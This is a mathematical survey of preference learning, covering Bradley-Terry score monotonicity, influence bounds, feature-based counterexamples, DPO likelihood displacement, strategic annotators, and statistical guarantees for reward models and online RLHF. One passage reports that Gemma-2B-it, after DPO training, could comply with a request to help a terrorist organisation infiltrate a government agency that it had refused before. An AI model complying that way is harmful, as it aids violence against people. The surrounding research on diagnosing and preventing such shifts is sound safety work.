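Let g be the gradient of the original loss, including the penalty, and û the original fit. Now improve A's result against B by δ, where δ = 1 turns a loss into a win. This adds δ to A's observed wins and subtracts δ from B's, so the new gradient is g(u) − δ(e_A − e_B). At the new fit û' the new gradient is zero, which means that g(û') = δ(e_A − e_B). Since g(û) = 0, strong monotonicity gives

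m|û' − û|² ≤ (g(û') − g(û))·(û' − û) = δ(e_A − e_B)·(û' − û).

The right-hand side is δ times the change in the gap between A's and B's utilities, so the gap must widen. But it would also widen if both fell and B's fell further.

Ruling that out requires the particular form of the Hessian. Treat A's result in this comparison as a number r that moves smoothly from 0 to 1, and let v be the rate at which the fitted utilities change with r. Differentiating the condition that the gradient is zero gives H(û)v = e_A − e_B. Strong monotonicity makes H invertible, so v exists. Written out for item k, the equation is

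c·v_k + Σ_j n_kj s'(û_k − û_j)(v_k − v_j) = 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other item.

Adding up these equations shows that the entries of v sum to zero, so at least one item's utility is rising. For the item k that rises fastest, every difference v_k − v_j is zero or positive and c·v_k is positive, so the left-hand side of its equation is positive. Only A's equation has a positive right-hand side, so this item must be A. This holds for every r from 0 to 1, so A's utility rises throughout the change.

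Fageot and colleagues prove score monotonicity for every Generalized Bradley-Terry model with a Gaussian prior, including those with graded answers. Their proof uses the *diagonal dominance* of the Hessian, meaning that each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, here by exactly c. The result also holds without a penalty if infinite utilities are allowed. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger statement that A gains on every other item, not just on B.

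### How far one answer can move the utilities

Strong monotonicity also limits the damage from a misclick. Let g' be the gradient after any edit to the data. The same inequality as before gives m|û' − û| ≤ |g(û')|, and because g'(û') = 0,

|û' − û| ≤ |g(û') − g'(û')| / m.

The utilities move by at most the change in the gradient divided by the strong monotonicity constant m. Flipping one binary answer between A and B changes A's entry of the gradient by 1 and B's by 1 in the opposite direction, a change of length √2. The penalty guarantees m ≥ c, so the flip moves the utilities by at most √2/c. Adding or deleting an answer changes the gradient by less than a flip does, so k edits of any kind move the utilities by at most k√2/c.

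In the example, the bound is 1.41 and the actual movement is 0.21. The bound is loose because it leaves out all the curvature that the other comparisons provide. With 1,000 comparisons per pair and the same win rates, flipping one answer would raise A's utility by only about 0.002. The bound cannot be improved in general, because with two items, a single comparison and a heavy penalty, flipping the answer moves the utilities by almost exactly √2/c.

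For graded answers of size at most r_max and a prior variance of σ² = 1/c, Fageot and colleagues give the bound 4√2 r_max σ². For a loss that counts each answer once, the argument above gives half of that, 2√2 r_max σ², because changing one answer alters two entries of the gradient by up to 2r_max each. Their loss includes every pair in both orders, as (A, B) and as (B, A), so each answer counts twice and changes the gradient twice as much. (Their proof leaves out this doubling, but it also uses a lemma that is too loose by a factor of two, so the final constant is right.) Binary answers coded as ±1/2 have r_max = 1/2, so the bound for a loss that counts each answer once is again √2/c.

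The bound is useless if answers have no maximum size, as under the Gaussian root law. With two items, one comparison, c = 1 and a root law with variance 1, an answer of 1 produces a gap of 0.67 and an answer of 1,000 a gap of 667. Answers are also unbounded under a Poisson law, where they are whole numbers, but the gap grows more slowly, roughly like the logarithm of the answer.

### When utilities depend on features

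The proof breaks down when the model computes utilities from features, as a reward model does.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a small counterexample. Each item i has a feature vector z_i and utility θ·z_i, where θ is a vector of learned weights. Item a has features (1, 0), item b has features (2, 0), and someone prefers a to b. The model can place a above b only by making the first weight negative, which also lowers a's utility. With a ridge penalty of c = 1 on the weights, the first weight falls from 0 to −0.40, so the utility of a falls from 0 to −0.40 and that of b falls from 0 to −0.80. An item with features (0, 1) stays at 0, so the preferred item now ranks below an item that the person never saw.

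If the feature were length, the model would have learned from a preference for one page over two that each additional page lowers utility. This is a reasonable inference from one answer, but the person said only that they preferred one page to two. Neural networks are not the cause, because the model is linear and its loss is strongly convex.

The gap between a and b did widen, as it always does in a linear model with a ridge penalty, because the strong monotonicity argument also works for θ, with z_a − z_b in place of e_A − e_B. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot and colleagues prove this for models that combine comparisons with ratings, by treating a rating as a comparison with an invisible reference item. They also extend the influence bound to models with features, where one edit moves the weights by at most 4σ² times the largest possible answer times the length of the longest feature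 vector. Answers about items with large feature values can therefore have more influence.

For two items, each item's own utility moves the right way exactly when the feature vectors are identical or their inner product is no larger than the squared length of the shorter one. Vectors of equal length always meet this condition, but if one is twice as long as the other, the angle between them must be at least 60 degrees.

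With more items, preferring an item can lower its utility even when all the feature vectors have the same length. The 2025 paper gives an example with five items and two sets of labels, such as a video's channel and its topic. The first set groups items 1, 2 and 3, and the second groups items 3, 4 and 5. With either set alone, preferring an item never lowers its utility. With both, the feature vectors still have equal lengths, but for some patterns of comparisons, preferring item 2 to item 3 lowers item 2's utility. Item 3, which is in both groups, falls in utility, and this lowers item 2's utility through the label they share.

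### Features that keep the guarantee

Fageot and colleagues show that a class of features they call *diffusion embeddings* restores score monotonicity. If the matrix X of inner products between the items' feature vectors is invertible, a ridge penalty on the weights amounts to a penalty of (c/2) uᵀX⁻¹u on the utilities. The Hessian with respect to the utilities is then cX⁻¹ plus the weighted graph Laplacian from the comparisons. If X⁻¹ has no positive off-diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row, then the Hessian has the same property, and the argument about the item whose utility rises fastest works as before. If X is not invertible, the definition of a diffusion embedding requires (X + λI)⁻¹ to have this property for every λ > 0.

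The name comes from an analogy with heat. Preferring A to B acts like a pump that moves heat from B to A. The heat then spreads between items that are similar or that people have compared, and some of it leaks away. A warms the most because the pump delivers heat there.

The most useful case has a single set of categories, such as the channels that videos belong to. Each video's utility is the sum of a term for its channel and a term of its own. If someone prefers video A to video B from another channel, with equal priors on all the terms and c = 1, the utilities of A and B become about 0.52 and −0.52. Another video from A's channel gets about 0.26, although nobody has compared it.

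More generally, for any features and any given pattern of comparisons, giving each item its own term ensures score monotonicity once these terms are large enough relative to the features. But the model then generalizes less from one item to another.

Fageot and colleagues tested how often features have this property by chance, using random Gaussian features for 2 to 15 items, with 1 to 15 features each. The guarantee was likely to hold when there were many features per item, and much less likely when items far outnumbered features. Adding an individual term for each item made it noticeably more likely. A language model's possible responses vastly outnumber its features, so these results are not encouraging for reward models, although the features of real responses are not random.

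They also used simulations to measure accuracy. With 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model with both features and individual terms had a lower error than a model with only one of them. In another simulation, with 20 items in up to 10 categories, adding the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given error. Both simulations generated the true utilities from the kind of model that did best, so they show how much good features help when they are available. Of the two setups, only the one with categories has a proof of score monotonicity, because the other used random features.

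### Neural networks and Direct Preference Optimization

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the response, π_ref is the probability under the model before this training, and β is a positive constant. Training then minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss with this reward. A response's reward rises when the model becomes more likely to produce it.

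The loss is no longer convex in the network's weights θ, so it can have many minima, and retraining after one new answer might end up somewhere else entirely. Bareilles and colleagues therefore prove a local result. Add a new comparison with a small weight ε to the training data, and let q be the gradient, with respect to θ, of the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition as before gives

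change in the gap ≈ ε s(−gap) q^T H⁻¹ q,

where H is the Hessian of the original loss at the original weights. The right-hand side is positive if H is positive definite. They call this *local pairwise monotonicity*. It holds under these conditions:

- The original weights are a local minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction.
- The rewards are smooth functions of the weights, and q is not zero.
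- The loss for one comparison is smooth and always falls as the gap grows. This is true for the Bradley-Terry loss. It is false for the variant called IPO, which pulls every gap towards a fixed target, so a preference can shrink a gap that is already larger than the target.
- The new comparison has a small enough weight, and retraining stays near the original minimum.

If the rewards are linear in the weights and the penalty is strongly convex, the gap cannot shrink, no matter how large the change is. These conditions hold when developers train only the last layer of a reward model with a ridge penalty.

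The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice. Standard DPO has no penalty on the weights. If a network can rank every training pair correctly, it can often keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps, just as the utility of an undefeated item grows without limit. The loss then has no minimum, so the theorem does not apply. Large networks also tend to have directions in which the loss is almost flat, and developers usually stop training before it settles.

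Bareilles and colleagues also show, without assuming a minimum, that a sufficiently small gradient step on a single comparison widens that comparison's gap if q is not zero. But the preferred response's reward rises only if the squared length of its gradient exceeds the inner product of the two responses' gradients. This is the same condition as in the example with a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 0), with gradients in place of features. In real training, each step averages over many comparisons, so the gap for an individual comparison can shrink.

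They tested what happens to individual scores by running DPO on six Llama models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that an AI system had judged. They measured the scores of the preferred and the rejected response before and after each gradient step. Both scores went up at some steps and down at others, so they were not monotone, which would have required the preferred response's score to rise and the rejected one's to fall at every step. The base models behaved somewhat better than the instruction-tuned ones, but not consistently. The paper shows these results as curves and does not count how often the scores moved the wrong way. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, which is about the gap.

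### Falling probabilities of preferred responses

Other researchers have found the same problem in the probabilities of responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), by Noam Razin and colleagues, describes it as *likelihood displacement*, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training even as it becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old language model, with DPO on 100 pairs of responses and recorded the average log-probability of the preferred responses and of the rejected ones.

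| Passes through the data | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold, but the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61, so a typical one became about 10²⁶ times less likely. A thousand passes through 100 examples is far more than anyone would use in practice, so a fall this large is not typical. Larger systems show the same pattern. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO on models that handle both images and text, and the preferred response's reward rose briefly and then declined.

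This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out. Suppose the preferred response falls from a probability of 10% to 2%, and the rejected one from 5% to 0.1%. The ratio rises from 2 to 20, so the loss goes down, even though the pair's combined probability has dropped from 15% to 2.1% and the difference has gone to responses that nobody judged.

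Sometimes those responses are the opposite of what the annotators wanted. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an example from Razin and colleagues. Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, at first refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency. It could comply after DPO training, which had moved probability away from refusals in general.

The main cause seems to be that all responses share the same weights. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) considers an idealised version of DPO in which each compared response has its own freely adjustable probability. This version is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in different variables, so a better result for one response raises its utility relative to every other response, and its probability must rise too. With shared weights, lowering the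 probability of a rejected response also lowers that of similar responses, which may include the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues report evidence that fits this explanation. They trace displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. Their measure, the *CHES score*, is the inner product of the two responses' summed internal states minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. This closely resembles the condition for a single gradient step. In their refusal experiments, removing the pairs with the highest scores, adjusted for response length, prevented the harmful shift. Removing these pairs could also work better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response.

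Researchers are still proposing remedies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses roughly constant, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how DPO measures the distance from the original model. It is not yet clear which works best. Anyone choosing training data now can sensibly start by filtering out near-identical pairs, because that requires no change to the loss.

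### Whether honest answers pay

An annotator's honest answer can backfire when utilities are computed from features or by a neural network, because reporting that A beat B can then lower A's utility. This never happens when every item has its own utility. In the example with a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 0), someone who wants a to rank above the item at (0, 1) does better by claiming to prefer b, which raises a's utility to 0.40. Fageot and colleagues warn that people who notice such effects may withdraw their data or start to answer tactically. Reporting a preference for a still helps someone who only wants a to rank above b, because it raises a's utility relative to b's.

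However, score monotonicity can reward dishonest answers. Since extra wins always help A, a rater who wants A to score highly has a reason to report that it beat every other item, even those the rater prefers. Graded answers strengthen this incentive, because a new answer raises A relative to B only if it favours A more than the model already predicts. Under the uniform root law, a fitted gap of 5 in A's favour predicts an average answer of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. An honest answer of 0.5 in A's favour would then lower A's utility, so the rater would do better to answer 1. The influence bound limits how much each exaggeration can help A but doesn't remove the incentive.

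Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who want to steer the trained model. They show that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences reward misreporting. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

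With k annotators, any method that makes honesty optimal for everyone achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for the group.

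Kleine Buening and colleagues instead fit a separate reward function to each annotator's answers and take the median of each weight across annotators. Exaggerating moves a median much less than it moves an average. They also choose the model's behaviour cautiously to allow for estimation errors. An annotator's possible gain from lying then shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes. This requires rewards that are linear in known features, enough freedom to adjust each feature of the model's behaviour separately, and data from each annotator that cover the possible behaviours well. It also requires knowing who gave each answer.

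Many paid annotators probably care more about finishing quickly than about what the model learns, so their incentive to answer honestly has to come from the payment. *Peer prediction* pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others, so that honest answers earn the most even when nobody knows the right ones. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that honesty is usually guaranteed only to maximize the average score, which is not enough when pay isn't proportional to the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold. For questions with two possible answers, they propose a mechanism in which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy.

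## Guarantees for reward models and the policies trained on them

In the data for a reward model, each response usually appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public leaderboard where 130 language models had 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each. When every response appears once, the comparison graph consists of disconnected pairs, so the guarantees for estimating a separate utility for each response don't apply. A reward model connects the responses through the features they share.

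### Features in place of items

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is linear in d known features, so that response y to prompt x has reward θ·z(x, y). The assumption is made with language models in mind. The features would be the model's final internal state, and training would fit only the last layer. This is a simplification, because developers usually adjust the earlier layers too.

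Fitting θ amounts to logistic regression on the difference in features between the two responses. If z and z' are the features of the responses in a comparison, the matrix

Q = average over the n comparisons of (z − z')(z − z')^T

takes the place of the graph Laplacian. If every response has a feature of its own, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, then Q is exactly L.

Scale the features so that no feature vector is longer than 1, and suppose that θ* and the fitted θ̂ have length at most B. Rewards then lie between −B and B. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* and |Δ|_Q² = Δ^T Q Δ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

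|Δ|_Q ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) / s'(2B)

for some constant C. The proof uses strong monotonicity in the norm of Q, much as the four-step derivation did for L. (Their lemma as printed has s'(B), but its proof gives s'(2B), which is correct because two rewards can differ by 2B.) If the comparisons leave some direction of θ undetermined, they add a small multiple of the identity to Q and a matching term to the bound.

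The square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the reward gaps between compared responses. The number of responses no longer appears because d now counts features. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and nearly equal rewards, the Fisher information predicts a typical error of √(4d/n) ≈ 0.40 in each gap. Fitting a separate utility for each response would require estimating 200,000 numbers from the same data.

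The bound also extends to pairs that nobody compared. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in any reward gap is at most

|Δ|_Q × √((z − z')^T Q⁻¹ (z − z')).

When each response has its own feature and the pseudo-inverse of Q is used in place of its inverse, the quantity under the root is n times the effective resistance between the two responses. With shared features, this quantity plays the same role and is large when few comparisons varied in the direction z − z'.

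### An accurate fit with a bad policy

A *policy* is a rule for choosing a response to each prompt. The simplest one picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Its *shortfall* is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the one it picks, averaged over prompts.

A small |Δ|_Q does not guarantee a small shortfall. The norm averages over the pairs that people compared, but the policy picks the response with the highest fitted reward from all responses, which tends to be one that the model overrates. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with one prompt, four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). People make n − 1 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, one comparison of responses 2 and 3, and none involving response 4.

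| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if 2 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Response 2 is worse than response 3 but still beats it with probability s(−1), or 27%. When it does, nothing else in the data contradicts the result, so the fit raises the first weight until θ̂ reaches its maximum length, which is 2 here. The last column of the table shows the outcome for large n. The policy then picks response 1 and loses 1.0 compared with response 4, so its expected shortfall is about 0.27. Collecting more data in the same proportions never helps, because only one comparison gives information about the first weight.

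Meanwhile, the estimation error tends to zero as n grows, as guaranteed. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but its direction counts for only 1/n in Q, so it contributes 2.36/√n to |Δ|_Q. This contribution is 0.11 when n = 500 and 0.02 when n = 10,000.

Zhu and colleagues state that the expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof only treats n above 500, but the claim is also true for smaller n. If response 2 beats response 3, the policy picks response 1 or 2 whenever the first fitted weight is positive. The limit on the length of θ̂ can prevent this only if response 1 wins nearly all its comparisons with response 2, which has a probability of at most about 2%. The expected shortfall is therefore at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

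### Pessimism and coverage

The remedy is to reduce each policy's estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues consider all weight vectors within a distance f of θ̂ in the norm of Q, where f comes from the error bound, so that the set very probably contains θ*. They give each policy the lowest average reward that any vector in the set assigns to it, and choose the policy for which this is highest. For linear rewards there is a formula:

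pessimistic reward = θ̂·(z̄ − v) − f √((z̄ − v)^T Q⁻¹ (z̄ − v)),

where z̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v is a reference vector fixed in advance.

In the example with v = 0 and n = 10,000, f must be at least 0.024 after the unlucky comparison for the set to contain the true weights. At that value, the correction lowers the estimated reward of response 1 by 2.36, to −0.90, and that of response 2 to −1.00. It lowers response 4 by only 0.024, to about 0.08, because thousands of comparisons give information about the second weight. Response 3 stays at 0, so the pessimistic policy correctly picks response 4.

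The general guarantee has a short proof. If the set contains θ*, no policy's pessimistic reward exceeds its true reward, measured relative to v. The chosen policy's pessimistic reward is at least as high as the best policy's. The shortfall is therefore no larger than the amount by which pessimism underrates the best policy, which gives

shortfall ≤ 2f √((z̄* − v)^T Q⁻¹ (z̄* − v)),

where z̄* is the average feature vector of the best policy. The square root is the *coverage coefficient*. The *coverage condition* is that it stays bounded, and it concerns only the best policy. The data can cover bad responses as poorly as they like. Since f shrinks like √(d/n), so does the shortfall.

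No method can improve on this worst-case rate when the reward range is fixed. Zhu and colleagues show that if d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough, every method has a shortfall of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with a coverage coefficient of at most Λ. Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each, and one of the two responses that might be best rarely appears in the comparisons. The bounds match only for a fixed reward range because the upper bound also contains the factor 1/s'(2B), which the lower bound lacks.

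The choice of v matters because comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a policy can be cautious only relative to a baseline, which v sets. Setting v = 0 in the example makes response 3 the baseline, since its features are all zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb, but in their example that would be response 2, which appears in every comparison. The policy would then pick response 1 or 2 whatever the single comparison with response 3 showed, because choosing response 3 or 4 would mean relying on the poorly known first weight. With this v, the coverage coefficient grows like √n, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

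Exact pessimism is impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a substitute. The substitute is rough because the penalty depends on how likely the starting model was to give a response, not on how well the comparisons determine that response's reward.

### Ranking several responses at once

Annotators can also rank K responses to the same prompt. In the *Plackett-Luce* model, the annotator first picks the best response, choosing each with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the best of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them.

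Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting the full Plackett-Luce likelihood both converge to the true weights, but that the full likelihood is more accurate with enough data. Splitting loses information because it treats the pairs from a ranking as independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds no information. When the responses are about equally good and each has its own utility, the amount of information lost can be calculated exactly.

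| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Independent comparisons with the same information | Extra squared error from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

The loss of accuracy is modest, but the error bars are affected more. Treating the pairs as independent makes the calculated variance too small by a factor of (K + 1)/3. For rankings of nine responses (K = 9), the standard errors should be 1.8 times as large.

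In simulations with three random features, Zhu and colleagues also found that the full likelihood had a lower error than splitting, with a larger advantage for K = 9 than for K = 4. Their finite-sample bound is worse for the full likelihood than for splitting by a factor of K², but they attribute this to a loose proof. Very long rankings are also difficult because people struggle to keep many options in mind, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

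### Neural reward models

Sun and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward is linear. In their setting a neural network takes an *embedding*, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 that represents a prompt and response, and outputs a reward. They measure error by the KL divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, capped so that it cannot be infinite. Their theorem bounds this error by a constant times

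(network depth) × (log n)² × n^(−a/(a + d)),

where a is larger for smoother and more regular preference probabilities. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The embedding is fixed, and the true reward depends on nothing else.
- The true preference probabilities are sufficiently smooth and regular.
- The network belongs to a suitable family for the amount of data.
- Training ends close to the lowest possible loss, within about the same margin as the bound itself.

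Nobody can easily check the last one for a large network.

The number of features now appears in the exponent. If a = 4, halving the error takes about four times as much data when d = 4, but about 2^1025 times as much when d = 4,096. The theorem implies that neural reward models eventually converge, but it doesn't explain why they work with realistic amounts of data. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. This may be part of the explanation, but the theorem doesn't use it.

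Sun and colleagues convert an error in the preference probability p into an error in reward by dividing it by roughly p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic function. An error of 0.001 in p becomes an error of 0.004 in the reward gap when p is 50%, but about 0.1 when p is 99%. The result holds in a large part of the embedding space, but not all of it. It also concerns responses like those in the training data, whereas a policy trained on the reward model may produce very different ones.

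### Wide reward ranges in online learning

In *online* learning, the language model writes new responses during training, people compare them, and developers refit the model to the enlarged dataset. The new comparisons can cover responses that a fixed dataset would miss. But *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bounds in all earlier guarantees for online learning under Bradley-Terry grow exponentially with the reward range, R_max. Some researchers had suspected this was unavoidable.

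The exponential arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, where dividing by the small slope s' magnifies any error in the win probability. At the widest gap, 1/s'(R_max) is roughly e^(R_max), or about 22,000 for a range of 10.

Comparing two responses with a much weaker one is an inefficient way to tell which is better. Suppose two new responses have rewards 6 and 8 above that of a response from the starting model. They beat it 99.75% and 99.97% of the time, so distinguishing these win rates at two standard deviations would take about 2,500 comparisons for each response. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and about seven comparisons are enough. Several earlier algorithms nevertheless draw the second response in each comparison from the starting model throughout.

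Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy in about R_max stages, each with a fixed opponent. In each comparison, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the opponent. The training objective includes a bonus for policies that might beat this opponent often. Because the bonus is based on win probabilities rather than rewards, the policy's win rate approaches the best possible one without any exponential factor. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage.

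If the opponent is far below the best response, the best response beats it almost always. The new policy must then also win well over half its comparisons, so its reward exceeds the opponent's by at least a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the opponent is no longer far below the best response. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response is at most 1 better than the opponent, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win probability, which removes the exponential factor.

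To reach a shortfall of ε, the algorithm needs on the order of d R_max^7 log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The seventh power is still large. An extra factor of e^(R_max) in the shortfall would add a factor of e^(2R_max) to the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, when R_max is 10, this exponential factor is 485 million, while R_max^7 is 10 million. When R_max is 5, the exponential factor is smaller, at 22,000 compared with 78,000 for R_max^7.

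The main theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that win probabilities are linear in d known features. The second assumption fits Bradley-Terry poorly, because rewards that are linear in features give nonlinear win probabilities. An appendix extends the result to more general models. The practical gain was small in a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where SE-POPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, against 72.4% for a standard online method without the bonus.

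The problem is worse for tasks with many steps. When people compare sequences of H actions, the total reward gap can be H times as large, so the bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a factor that grows exponentially with H.

### Logarithmic regret from greedy sampling

*Regret* is the total shortfall over T rounds of online learning. In standard problems it must grow at least like √T in the worst case, and algorithms usually need optimism to reach this rate, meaning that they favour responses that might turn out to be good. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that a *greedy* algorithm, which simply trusts the fitted reward, can have regret that grows only like log T. The difference is that they change the objective to

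average reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the starting model.

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(η × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since rewards here lie between 0 and 1, every policy the algorithm might choose keeps each response's probability between e^(−η) and e^η times its original value. Ordinary sampling therefore continues to provide information about every response the starting model can produce.

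The logarithm comes from the curvature of the new objective. Near its maximum, a reward error of size ε lowers the objective by an amount proportional to ε². After t rounds, ε² shrinks like 1/t, so the losses over T rounds add up to about log T. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to ε, which shrinks like 1/√t, and the total grows like √T. Over a million rounds, the sums of 1/t and 1/√t are about 14 and 2,000.

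Wu and colleagues' regret bound for Bradley-Terry is of order e^η d log(NT/δ). N is again the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and d is the *Eluder dimension*, which measures how often a new comparison can still be surprising given the earlier ones. A weak penalty makes the bound useless, since e^η is about 22,000 when η = 10. The regret is also measured against the best policy under the penalised objective, whose expected reward may be well below that of the best response.

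For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². Their theorem requires the data to cover everything the starting model might produce, so it does not apply to the example with four responses, where response 4 never appears in the data and trusting the fit fails at any sample size. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2η + 1), or 1.3 billion when η = 10. In their simulations with six responses, five features and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimistic methods, and its regret grew at a similar rate.

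### Which pairs to label

The bound for linear rewards suggests a simple way to choose pairs. Zhu and colleagues propose asking about the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain, which is the pair with the largest (z − z')^T Q⁻¹ (z − z'). When each item has its own utility, this is the pair with the highest effective resistance. The rule doesn't account for the logistic slope, so it can select comparisons with predictable answers.

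Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, avoid this problem by working in rounds. In each round, their algorithm repeatedly queries the pair whose preference is most uncertain, then discards options unlikely to be the best. The surviving options have increasingly similar utilities, so later comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve. The regret is of order √(Γ(T) T), up to logarithmic factors, where Γ(T) measures how much T answers can reveal about the utility function. An earlier bound was of order Γ(T) κ² √T, where κ is the largest value of 1/s' and exceeds 22,000 for utilities between −5 and 5. The new rate matches the best known rate for feedback given as numerical scores. The guarantee requires a utility function of limited complexity, in a class known in advance.

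Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts. If rewards are normally distributed and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, they pick the better response 67% of the time when the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 78% of the time when it is 2. Mixing prompts widens the average gap between the two responses' rewards, and Sun and colleagues prove that it makes annotators more accurate under fairly general conditions.

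This seems to conflict with the advice to compare responses of similar reward. A predictable comparison can have an accurate label and still be uninformative, because it adds little curvature. A near-tie between almost identical responses also gives little information about the weights. With a single feature, a comparison's information about the weight is proportional to t² s'(t), where t is the reward gap. This is largest at t ≈ 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Comparisons across prompts are therefore useful if they increase the differences in features without making the answers obvious. They also determine the relative level of rewards on different prompts, though a policy that only chooses among responses to the same prompt doesn't need this. The argument assumes that people can compare answers to different questions as reliably as answers to the same one, which seems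 doubtful.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, set out where DPO's formula for the reward comes from. The derivation starts from the same penalised objective, with β = 1/η:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

1. **The best policy.** For a given reward r, define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*), averaged over prompts. Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π*.

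2. **The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

3. **The reward gap.** Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for two responses to one prompt. It therefore cancels in the difference between their rewards.

4. **The loss.** Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the trained model π in place of π*, gives

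loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−β[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])).

The constant that cancels is the arbitrary shift in each prompt's rewards, which comparisons can't determine. β controls how much a reward gap changes the policy. At a gap of 1, training multiplies the odds of the model giving the better response instead of the other by 2.7 if β = 1 and by 22,000 if β = 0.1.

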